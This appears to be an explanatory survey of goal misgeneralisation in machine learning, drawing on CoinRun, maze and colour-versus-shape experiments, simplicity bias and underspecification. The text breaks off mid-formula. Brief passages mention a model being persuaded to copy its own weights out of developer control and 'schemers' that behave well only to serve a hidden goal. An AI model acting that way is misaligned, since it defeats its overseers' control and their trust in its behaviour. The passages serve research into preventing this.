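# Training on many distributions or one, and whether a learned objective generalises

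## What is a learned objective, and what makes a set of training distributions diverse?

Machine learning builds software by adjusting a model until it does well on examples, rather than by writing out rules. Designers also want the model to do the right thing in situations that weren't in its training. That depends on whether the model stays competent in those situations and on what goal its competence serves. Researchers call that goal a learned objective. An obvious way to get the objective right is to train on more varied situations, but how well this works depends largely on what "varied" means.

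### How training shapes a model

Most current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training changes the weights when the model makes mistakes, and no programmer chooses the patterns the network comes to rely on.

In supervised learning, every training example comes with its correct answer. A photograph of a fork, for example, comes with the label "fork". Training pushes the model's outputs toward those answers. The model can learn to use any feature of the photographs that predicts the labels, whether or not a person would call that feature the reason for the label.

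In reinforcement learning, a model (usually called an agent) acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward instead of correct answers to copy. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over several actions, to each situation.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training for systems such as chatbots. The model learns from billions or trillions of pieces of text, pictures or audio, often by predicting what comes next, and acquires broad knowledge without being trained for a particular use. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen dataset, using supervised examples or rewards (such as those based on people's ratings of answers). Developers use it to shape how the model behaves as well as what it can do, so a chatbot's objective, if it has one, results from training on several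 distributions in sequence.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the round. A program generates levels with endlessly varied layouts, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

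The *training distribution* is the range of situations a model trains on and how often each occurs. Here it is every level the program can generate with a coin at the far right. The *deployment distribution* is the range of situations the model meets in use. The researchers simulated a shift from one to the other by placing the coin at random.

The *intended objective* is what the designers want the model to pursue, which here is getting the coin. The *behavioural objective* is whichever objective best explains what the model does, in both new and old situations. "Go to the right-hand end" is a *proxy*, a goal or feature that correlates with the intended objective in training but may not elsewhere. When the coin was moved, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a model stays competent in new conditions but pursues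 a proxy instead of the intended objective.

The reward was correct, since the agents received it only for collecting coins. Their failure is separate from goal misspecification, in which the reward is badly chosen.

In a new environment, an agent can lose its competence, or it can stay competent and pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes both failures in an agent that earns reward by visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and that trains alongside an expert bot which already does so. When the agent's view is turned upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map. When the expert is replaced with a bot that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully follows that bot around the obstacles and keeps losing reward, even though it can observe its past reward. Its competence at following the bot leaves it worse off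 than acting at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1.

The remedies can also differ. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans ahead using a biased estimate of reward. Improving its predictions of how the world works may make it plan more competently toward the wrong goal.

The two failures are not always easy to tell apart. Shah and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralisation" only when the model is still capable of the intended task, meaning that some quick tuning would bring the ability out, and they call that definition provisional. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that outside the laboratory the wrong goal may often cause a failure of capability too. An observer will then struggle to tell which went wrong.

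### Reading an objective off behaviour

In this literature, saying that an agent "has the objective" of reaching the right-hand end is a claim about its behaviour. Shah and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which holds that it is reasonable to treat a system as having a goal when doing so predicts what the system will do. Their definition does not require the network to represent the goal or desire it, and it allows several goals to fit the same behaviour.

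Langosco and colleagues turned the idea into a calculation. Take a trajectory $\tau$, the record of one run, and compare two probabilities:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The left-hand sum gives the probability of the run if an agent pursuing a reward function $R$ produced it, averaged over candidate reward functions with prior weights $\eta(R)$. The right-hand sum does the same for "devices" $d$, which are fixed rules with no goal. Goal misgeneralisation means that reward is low in the new conditions while $p_{\text{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average. In a small grid world, the method gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a policy that went to the goal's old location, and about 0.07 to one that got stuck after its starting point moved. The method is mostly limited to grid worlds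 because useful priors are hard to define and the sums soon become intractable.

An agent's behaviour also tends to fit several descriptions of its goal. The CoinRun agents could have been heading right or heading for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues had to build levels with a permeable end wall to find out, and the agents carried on to the right. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, give the example of a mouse in a maze, whose goal could be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. Each of these answers can be divided further, and they conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Goals can also be too easy to attribute. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) gives the example of a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C, which technically counts as having the goal of doing so, just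 as a rock technically counts as having the goal of rolling downhill.

Even an observer who knows what a system is trying to maximise cannot always predict its next choice. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that has learned exactly how each treatment affects its patients, and then has to treat new patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. They construct two possible internal models of the disease that give the same predictions for all the earlier data but lead to opposite treatments for the new patients.

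Limited ability also makes it harder to infer a system's objective from its behaviour. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model navigate text-based mazes to a goal square, and in some mazes they left a key that opened nothing. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of those runs but picked up the key in 17%, and three quarters of its wasted moves went toward the key. This could reflect a weak objective of collecting keys or just poor navigation. A system with an unintended objective might also behave well as long as good behaviour served that objective. An observer of animals can start from drives such as feeding and fleeing, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that there is far more uncertainty about which drives, if any, to attribute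 to language models.

Still, attributing an objective to an agent can help predict its behaviour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to fetch objects of a particular colour and shape from mazes, then put each agent in mazes with two objects, a choice it had never faced in training. They gave each object a single score, fitted to some of the pairs, and the scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs they had held back. Nothing in the training required the agents to be so consistent. Rajcic and Søgaard may well be right that there is no final fact about which cheese the mouse is after, but "coin" and "right-hand end" still predict different behaviour once the coin moves. A behavioural objective is probably best treated as a prediction about what an agent will do, well supported in situations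 similar to those where it has been tested and doubtful in less similar ones.

### How far out is "out of distribution"?

Researchers often call test cases in distribution if they come from the same source as the training data, and out of distribution if they don't. The second category is too broad. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) compares this classification to the sorites paradox, the puzzle about how many grains make a heap, because some images with entirely new labels are very close in content to training images.

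In *Broadening the training set for alignment*, Seth Herd compares the training data to an island and new cases to places on or around it. Suppose a network learns to recognise forks from pictures. A familiar fork, shown at an angle held out of training, is on land. A new fork of similar design is near the shore, which is about where Herd puts most current tests of AI systems. If training covered forks with three tines and with five, a four-tined fork is in a lake, because familiar cases surround it but none is close to it on the feature that matters. If training covered three to five tines, a six-tined fork is in a bay, because its material, shape and lighting are familiar but its number of tines is outside the training range. A two-tined wooden fork, seen from below through a transparent table against the light, is far out at sea. Herd thinks that hoping a model trained as a chatbot would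 behave well if it ran the world means relying on generalisation similarly far from the training data.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example in which an agent trains in simulated worlds where either friction ranges from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity ranges from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. A world with friction of 0.5 and gravity of 1 is within the training distribution. Setting both to 0.5 combines values the agent has only seen separately, which the survey calls combinatorial interpolation. The agent had no chance to learn that friction and gravity could vary together. Friction of 0.2 is extrapolation, because it is outside the training range.

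The coin and the end of the level pose a similar difficulty, since they always appeared together in training. A level with a moved coin looks almost exactly like a training level, and only the link between the two features has changed. *OoD-Bench* (2021) measures two kinds of shift, which *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) defines. In a *diversity shift*, test cases come from a region of inputs that training never covered. In a *correlation shift*, an accidental link in the training data changes or reverses. One kind or the other dominates most of the datasets that *OoD-Bench* examined, and most algorithms did not do equally well on both. Good performance on unfamiliar-looking inputs is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm will handle a moved coin.

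The diversity of training distributions is harder to assess for language models. There is no agreed way to measure the distance between two prompts, and the difference that matters may be as abstract as whether anyone will check the answer.

### What "diverse" can mean

The easiest way to add variety is to generate more examples of one kind. CoinRun's generator could supply ten times as many levels, each with a new layout but with the coin still at the right-hand end. That helps an agent learn to jump and dodge in general instead of memorising a route. But it doesn't distinguish getting the coin from reaching the end of the level as the goal. Langosco and colleagues remark that the variety already in their levels was not enough and that "diversity of a different sort is needed".

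*Irrelevant variation* changes features that should not affect the right action, such as the background of a level or the wording of a question. Herd's example is a 2016 experiment in which a system learned to fly from simulated images alone. Varying the wall colours, textures, lighting and furniture greatly helped it cope with real rooms. This sort of variation breaks only the links between the right action and the features the designers thought to vary, so repainting every wall in CoinRun would not change the coin's position.

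A *distinguishing situation* is one in which pursuing the proxy and pursuing the intended objective call for different actions, as in a level with the coin halfway along. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, make this exact. Let $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in level $\theta$ under the intended objective $R$ (with later rewards counting for less), and let $\tilde R$ be the proxy. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended objective:

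$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq\arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

Training in such levels never penalises pursuing the proxy, however many levels there are. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is ideal for the proxy scores more than a chosen amount $C$ below the best possible policy on the intended objective. This shortfall is the policy's *regret*, and training can correct it. Herd wants language models to train on situations of this type, such as one where a user argues persuasively that the model should help copy its own weights out of its developer's control.

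"Diverse" can also mean that the data come from several sources whose labels the learner can see. Suppose one studio's levels put the coin at the far right nine times in ten, and another's six times in ten. If the levels are pooled in equal parts without labels, the agent faces one wider distribution, in which the coin is at the far right three times in four. With labels, a learning method could detect that the value of going right differs between the studios while the value of reaching the coin does not. A mixture of distributions is itself a distribution, so the number of sources matters in its own right only if the training method uses the boundaries between them. However, *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an earlier comparison in which agents that could see which setting they were in did not always do better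 than agents trained on the unlabelled mixture.

When designers add an unusual environment to training, they can no longer use it to test how a system behaves in unseen conditions. Langosco and colleagues mixed levels with randomly placed coins into training, and they note that this experiment is the one exception to their rule of testing agents only in unseen environments. Success on those levels shows that the agents learned what they practised. Testing whether they would pursue the coin in general requires a change that training left out, perhaps a level that runs from right to left. A language model trained on staged dilemmas likewise has to be tested on new ones, but a dilemma odd enough to be new may also be recognisable as a test.

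## Why can one training distribution leave the objective undetermined?

The CoinRun agents learned to run to the end of the level, although only the coin earned a reward. In their training levels, pursuing the coin and pursuing the end of the level led to the same actions and the same reward, so the rewards didn't show which goal the designers wanted. Which goal an agent learns then depends on its *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer some solutions among those that fit the data equally well.

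### Listing the candidates

In a simplified game, the agent starts in the middle of a level and finishes the round by running to either end. One end has a coin and one end has a wall (sometimes the same end), and only the coin earns a reward. Three yes-or-no features describe a level: whether the coin is on the right, whether the wall is on the right, and whether it is daytime. The table shows where the agent would go under each of three candidate goals in four training distributions, each made up of one type of level.

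| Training distribution | Coin on right? | Wall on right? | Daytime? | "Get the coin" | "Go right" | "Reach the wall" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: original | yes | yes | yes | right | right | right |
| B: new scenery | yes | yes | no | right | right | right |
| C: coin moved | no | yes | yes | left | right | right |
| D: coin and wall moved | no | no | yes | left | right | left |

All three goals fit distribution A. Adding B rules out none of them, because the agent still goes right under all three. Adding C rules out both proxies, since an agent that runs right in those levels gets no reward. If the designers add D instead of C, they rule out "go right" but not "reach the wall", because the coin and the wall move together. A hundred more distributions that kept the coin beside the wall wouldn't rule out that proxy either. The number of distributions matters much less than whether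 the candidate goals lead to different behaviour in them.

Adding C narrows down the objective less than the table suggests. Three yes-or-no features allow eight types of level, so there are $2^8=256$ possible rules for choosing left or right. Training on A leaves 128 rules that fit, A and B together leave 64, and A, B and C leave 32. One of the 32 is "get the coin by day and go right at night". Only a night-time level with the coin on the left would rule it out, so new scenery does help when it appears together with a moved coin. Only training on all eight types would leave a single rule, and real environments have far more than three features. Designers therefore always rely on inductive bias to some extent, if only to avoid strange rules like the day-and-night one. They also need the distinguishing levels to be common enough to affect training. For example, some policies that Abdel Sadek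 and colleagues trained remained capable in such levels but pursued the proxy.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a set of training distributions ambiguous between the training objective $U$ and another objective $\tilde U$ if both have the same optimal policies in every distribution in the set. Suppose that the set is ambiguous, that $\tilde U$ leads to very poor results by the standard of $U$ somewhere outside training, and that the training method might produce any agent that is optimal on the training distributions. They prove that the method may then produce an agent that pursues $\tilde U$ in new conditions. The theorem gives no probability for this outcome, and it would not apply to a training method with a strong enough bias toward $U$.

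In one of their examples, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and a model learns to predict the labels. Even if every label is right, the model could have learned to judge whether code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. The second objective is a proxy that is hard to remove, because the two differ on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, and the engineer cannot label that code properly. Adding more code that the engineer can judge doesn't help. If the engineer makes mistakes in a learnable pattern, the data favour the proxy, and Friedl and colleagues prove that every fully capable agent will then predict the engineer's judgement.

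### Which candidate tends to win

Langosco and colleagues identify two conditions that goal misgeneralisation requires. The training environment must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended objective in training but diverge from it later. Almost any realistic task meets both conditions, so they conclude that whether goal misgeneralisation occurs depends mostly on inductive bias. They expect a model to learn the proxy instead of the intended objective when the proxy is simpler or denser, meaning that it provides feedback more often. For example, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but people care more about food and love, which come up far more often than the birth of a descendant.

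Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, a tendency known as *simplicity bias*. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested how strong it is, using images that each had a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using the digit alone. Shuffling the photographs among the images hardly changed the networks' outputs, while shuffling the digits reduced performance to chance. The networks could have learned from the photographs, since one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when only the photograph identified the class.

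The same researchers built artificial datasets and measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed to draw the boundary between two classes. A network given one simple feature and 249 complex ones, all perfectly predictive, used only the simple one. In another dataset, the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature allowed 100%. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new examples. This is worse than the situation in the table, because the training data included examples that contradicted the simple rule.

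One explanation is that learning an easy feature removes the pressure to learn others. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, analyse this for a common training loss, $\log(1+e^{-y\hat y})$, where $y$ is the correct label (1 or −1) and $\hat y$ is the network's output. The strength with which an example pushes on the output is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\,y\hat y}}$$

An undecided network has $\hat y=0$, and each example pushes with strength 0.5. Once an easy feature has raised $y\hat y$ to 5, the strength is about 0.007, some 75 times weaker, so the example does little to teach the network a second feature, even a better one. In a small demonstration, shifting two groups of points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, made a network neglect one of two useful directions. Longer training and the usual remedies for overfitting did not change this. The effect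 can also be useful, since it keeps a network from learning minor features that would only fit noise.

Researchers call the result *shortcut learning*, in which a model relies on an easy feature that works on data from the training source but fails elsewhere. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) found that a network relied more on an easy feature that predicted the label 80% of the time than on a harder one that predicted it 90% of the time. A feature can be easy just because it is large. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023), each image contained a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class. A standard network relied too heavily on the circle when it was the bigger shape, even if the square was more reliable. In the paper's artificial data, deeper networks showed more of this bias, and purely linear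 models showed little.

### What recent work has revised

These experiments might suggest that the simplest proxy always wins. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that the winner depends on the amount of data. They treat learning as compression. A rule $p$ costs $L(p)$ bits to describe, plus an average of $D(p)$ extra bits per example to correct its predictions. With $N$ examples the total is $L(p)+N\,D(p)$, and the learner should settle on the rule with the lowest total. A robust rule that is more complex than a proxy but predicts better therefore wins once

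$$N>\frac{L(p_{\text{robust}})-L(p_{\text{proxy}})}{D(p_{\text{proxy}})-D(p_{\text{robust}})}$$

Suppose the robust rule takes 200 more bits to describe than the proxy. If the proxy needs an extra 0.01 bits per example, the switch to the robust rule takes 20,000 examples. If more varied training raises this to 0.1 bits, the switch takes 2,000. If the proxy never fails in training, as when the coin is always at the far right, it needs no extra bits, and no amount of data brings about the switch.

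To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained networks to say whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5. With more data, networks switched from relying on the digit's colour, an unreliable clue, to relying on its shape. In a second set-up, the images carried watermarks that predicted the label better than shape did, but only for a network that had memorised many patterns. With enough data, these networks switched from shape to watermark, which made them less robust. Across the configurations tested, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The theory assumes that each rule uses a separate set of features, and real networks switch gradually, but the results show that more data from the same sources can first stop a network relying on one proxy and then lead it to rely on another.

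Other recent work questions how universal simplicity bias is. Earlier work reported that image networks classify by texture where people use shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed one type of visual clue at a time and found that the networks mostly used local details of shape. Models for medical images relied more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images more on texture. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, changed the bias by learning new activation functions, the small formulas that determine how each unit responds to its input. The learned functions barely improved on the standard ones for classifying ordinary images, but functions that favoured more complex solutions worked better than the standard ones on tables of data and for predicting numerical values.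 Where shortcuts were available, different functions led networks to use different image features. Simplicity bias is real, but the proxy it favours depends on the architecture and the data.

### Equal scores, different models

Where the bias is weak, the result can depend on chance. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. Its simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, early infections grow at a rate of $\beta-1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how long people stay infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference. A $\beta$ of 0.3 per day with a $D$ of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, as does a $\beta$ of 0.7 with a $D$ of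 2 days. But the share of the population infected at the peak is about 30% in the first case and under 5% in the second.

They then trained 50 copies of an image network that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation grew to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the standard test poorly predicted its accuracy on damaged images. Networks for diagnosing eye disease also varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training.

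An experiment with BERT, an early language model, bears more closely on proxies. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each pretrained version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The resulting models all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary test. But the correlation between how strongly a model associated occupations with women and the actual share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some models relied on a gender stereotype far more than others, and the ordinary test scores did not show which ones.

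Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, have since traced such differences to what a model learns in pretraining. They pretrained 278 small language models on statements about the relative positions of 5,175 cities, changing only the seed, and the models' final pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities, using examples whose cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. Median accuracy was 89% on new questions that also kept to one region. On questions that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and most models showed no real generalisation.

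In a separate version of the experiment, giving a model the cities' true coordinates raised average accuracy on the mixed questions from 17% to 90%. Yang and Park also trained two poor models to match a good model's internal representation of the cities, which raised their accuracy to 27% and 28%. Training them to match its outputs did not improve their accuracy. So two models can agree on most of the training text and still learn different things from a later, narrow dataset.

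Such variation may not affect everything a model does. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of language models and found that training proceeded very consistently across seeds, with a few outliers. Yang and Park's results, like those on pixelated images, concern competence, and a model that miscalculates an angle hasn't necessarily adopted another goal. The CoinRun agents, by contrast, learned to move right across several seeds, which suggests a strong bias toward one proxy more than chance. Retraining with new seeds can reveal an ambiguity in the objective when chance determines which goal the model learns, but not when a bias produces the same goal every time.

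### When one distribution may be enough

Inductive bias can also favour the intended objective. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) describes 20 tasks in which the labels fitted both a linguistic feature of a sentence and a superficial one. Versions of the language model RoBERTa could represent the linguistic features after little pretraining, but needed far more before they tended to use them. The version pretrained on about 30 billion words used them with some regularity, even though its fine-tuning data were just as ambiguous. One ambiguous distribution can therefore be enough if earlier training has made the intended concept easier to use than the alternatives. Part of the necessary variety then comes from pretraining, which may also help explain why narrow fine-tuning sometimes has broad effects.

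It is much less clear whether the same holds for the goals of advanced AI systems. A model with a mistaken belief about the world will often get evidence against it when its plans fail, but a model with an unintended goal can succeed at everything it attempts and get no such correction. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that reinforcement learning would favour the behaviour of several very different systems, including one that seeks reward for its own sake, one with a collection of habits tied to particular contexts, and one with an almost arbitrary long-term goal.

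Simplicity does not clearly determine which objective a system learns. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* compares a system that aims to do whatever training rewards with a "schemer", which does so only to serve a hidden long-term goal. Both are simple in that they have a single goal for every context. The schemer also has to work out when good behaviour serves its goal, and this reasoning might be lost if it never affects what the schemer does in training. That is a reason to expect fewer schemers, but not a reason to expect the intended objective over the pursuit of reward.

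## What goal does a game-playing agent learn when its training levels are varied?

Researchers can't tell from arguments about simplicity which goal an agent will learn, so they have trained agents to find out. Small games suit this work because a program generates the levels, and researchers can vary one feature while holding the others fixed. Even agents trained on huge numbers of levels learned proxies for the intended objective until the levels varied in the feature that distinguished the two. Games differed a good deal in how much of this variety agents needed and which proxy they learned without it.

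### Moving the coin

CoinRun began as a test of whether agents can play levels they have never seen. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), agents trained on enough levels for long enough learned to play nearly perfectly on any level the game's generator could produce.

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. That much variety gave the agents robust skills, the first of the paper's two conditions for goal misgeneralisation. Agents that see too few levels tend to memorise sequences of moves, and they get stuck when the layout changes. An agent that has practised on 100,000 layouts can cross a level it has never seen, so it can also run capably past the coin.

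The researchers then trained more agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Agents missed the coin far less often when it was moved in 2% of levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, and larger shares helped more. The share needed varied by task in later grid-world tests, where Abdel Sadek and colleagues needed about 10% in two tasks and 1% in a third.

An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it sometimes, so counting missed coins can understate its failures. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the original experiment and found that the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A crude rule that only moved and jumped to the right got the coin in 55.50% of levels, and the trained agent's small advantage could come from its skill at avoiding monsters and pits, so its score is weak evidence that it partly learned the intended objective.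 In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall repeatedly with the coin in view behind it. Shah and colleagues also replicated the experiment, and their agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible.

Armstrong and colleagues, two of whom work for Aligned AI, used the game to demonstrate the company's proprietary method. Their agent collected images from 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward, and the method produced two candidate reward functions that fitted the original training. A person picked the right one, and the agent trained further on levels with moved coins, using that function as its reward. It then got the coin in 71.70% of levels. So situations missing from the original training can help even when nobody supplies rewards for them, though this agent had already trained on such levels when it was tested.

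### Cheese in a corner

Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse to find cheese in generated mazes. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the mouse went to that corner in testing, wherever the cheese was. The researchers then placed the cheese anywhere within a region around the corner, and increased the region's size from 1 to 16. Training with larger regions improved results in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But the mouse kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because "go to the corner" was already an imperfect guide to the reward in training.

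Agents needed less variation in training in CoinRun than in the maze. Shah and colleagues trained agents with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level, and these agents went on to collect coins anywhere in the level. The two teams used different networks and training algorithms, which may account for some of the difference. The layout of the games probably matters too. A CoinRun level runs from left to right, so an agent can succeed wherever the coin is by running right and taking the coin when it gets there. In a maze, heading for the corner and taking any cheese nearby fails when the cheese is far from the route. The CoinRun agents may therefore have kept some tendency to run right that the test could not reveal.

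*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of the maze agents more closely and found such a mixture. The agent had been trained with the cheese always in a 5 × 5 region in the corner. The researchers tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square, and it reached the cheese in about 71% of them. Predictions based on three distances, including the distance from this fork to the cheese, were right 82% of the time. Straight-line distance mattered even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps, which suggests that cheese attracted the agent more when it was visibly close.

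Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network. At one stage of processing, 11 of its 128 grids of numbers tracked the position of the cheese. Raising a single number in one of these grids, out of 32,768 across all 128, often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze. The network had therefore learned to seek cheese as well as the corner, and the maze affected which one it pursued. Partial variety in the training levels seems to have given it some of the intended objective without removing the proxy.

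Better feedback does not always make up for a lack of variety in the training levels. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) showed the language model GPT-4 examples of a maze agent's behaviour. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the cheese and its location were impossible to tell apart. It then compared pairs of runs from mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, and the researchers turned its preferences into a new reward, which they used to continue training the agent in the original mazes. Results improved for seven sizes of the region where the cheese could appear during training, but not when the cheese had only one possible position. In that case, going to the corner and going to the cheese were still the same thing in every training maze, so the new reward had nothing to correct.

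### Colour or shape?

The coin and cheese experiments each tested an object against a location. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues tested two visual features, colour and shape, against each other. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem). Because the training levels fit both goals equally well, this result counts as goal misgeneralisation if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, and as a success if they wanted it to seek yellow things.

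Whether these networks appear to prefer colour to shape can depend on the colours tested and the random seed. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to study this preference. They found that shrinking the game's images for the network made the line disappear about half the time, and the gem only about a fifth of the time. After they fixed this, most agents still chose the gem over a red line. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line, while others that differed only in their random seed chose the gem.

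Their explanation is that the network receives each image as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel, and which one it uses depends largely on chance. In a version with black backgrounds, an agent's choice between red and green lines accounted for about 56% of the variation in its choice between the red line and the yellow gem. The apparent preference for a colour or a shape was therefore at least partly a side effect of how computers store images. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly favoured a white gem over a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

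More recent results show the opposite. The maze agents that Brown and Young trained in 2026, using a different network and different objects, generalised more by shape than by colour, and crosses had the strongest influence. No rule about colour and shape seems to hold across these experiments, so designers who care which feature an agent learns would need to include levels where the two do not occur together.

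### Useful things and situations that come later

A proxy can also be a means to the intended objective. In the game Keys and Chests, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent only for opening chests, each of which used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the round trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying. Key collection may have been the easier goal to learn because the agent had to pick up a key before every reward in training.

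Shah and colleagues tested for a similar failure by varying the length of training rounds. Their agent moved around a grid that started with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It gained 1 point for each apple and lost 1 point when a monster attacked, unless it had a shield, in which case the shield and the monster both disappeared. The best strategy is to collect shields until the monsters are gone, then collect apples. The researchers trained agents on rounds of 25, 100 or 200 steps, and tested all of them on rounds of 200.

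Monsters are almost always around in the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields does about as well as one that prefers them only when it needs them. The agents trained on short rounds kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and ate fewer apples than the agents trained on 200 steps. Their behaviour was somewhere between the proxy and the intended objective. Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost identically to those trained on 200. All the agents had at least three billion steps of training, so more practice in short rounds did not make up for missing the later part of the game. Even in short rounds, apples always earned points and shields never did, but this evidence wasn't enough to remove the proxy.

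The agents created the new conditions themselves by destroying the monsters. In another of the team's games, an agent earned a point for each tree it cut down, and new trees grew faster when more were standing. At first the agent was so clumsy that cutting faster was always better. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum rate of regrowth to zero, the forest never recovered. An agent's early experience may therefore lack the situations that would distinguish one goal from another because the agent isn't yet capable enough to cause them.

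The training of the agent that followed its partner through the coloured spheres was not designed to mislead it. Training sometimes removed the partner partway through a round, which made the agent more capable because it learned to remember the route. But this did not separate "follow the partner" from "visit the spheres in the right order", because the partners it met were experts. Following them was always good, so the agent had no reason to check whether a partner was any use. Its developers proposed training it with a wider range of partners, so that it would learn whom to follow.

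### When the variety comes in stages

The agents in these experiments mostly trained on one mixture of levels throughout. Brown and Young studied what happens when training comes in stages, as it does for chatbots. They trained agents to fetch one object, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of them to fetch another. Goals from the first stage persisted after the second. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more, and they valued the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have.

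A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose that the value of an object to an agent is the sum of a weight for its colour, $w_c$, and a weight for its shape, $w_s$, and that training raises both equally until the total reaches a target $V$. Each weight then changes by

$$\Delta w=\frac{V-(w_c+w_s)}{2}$$

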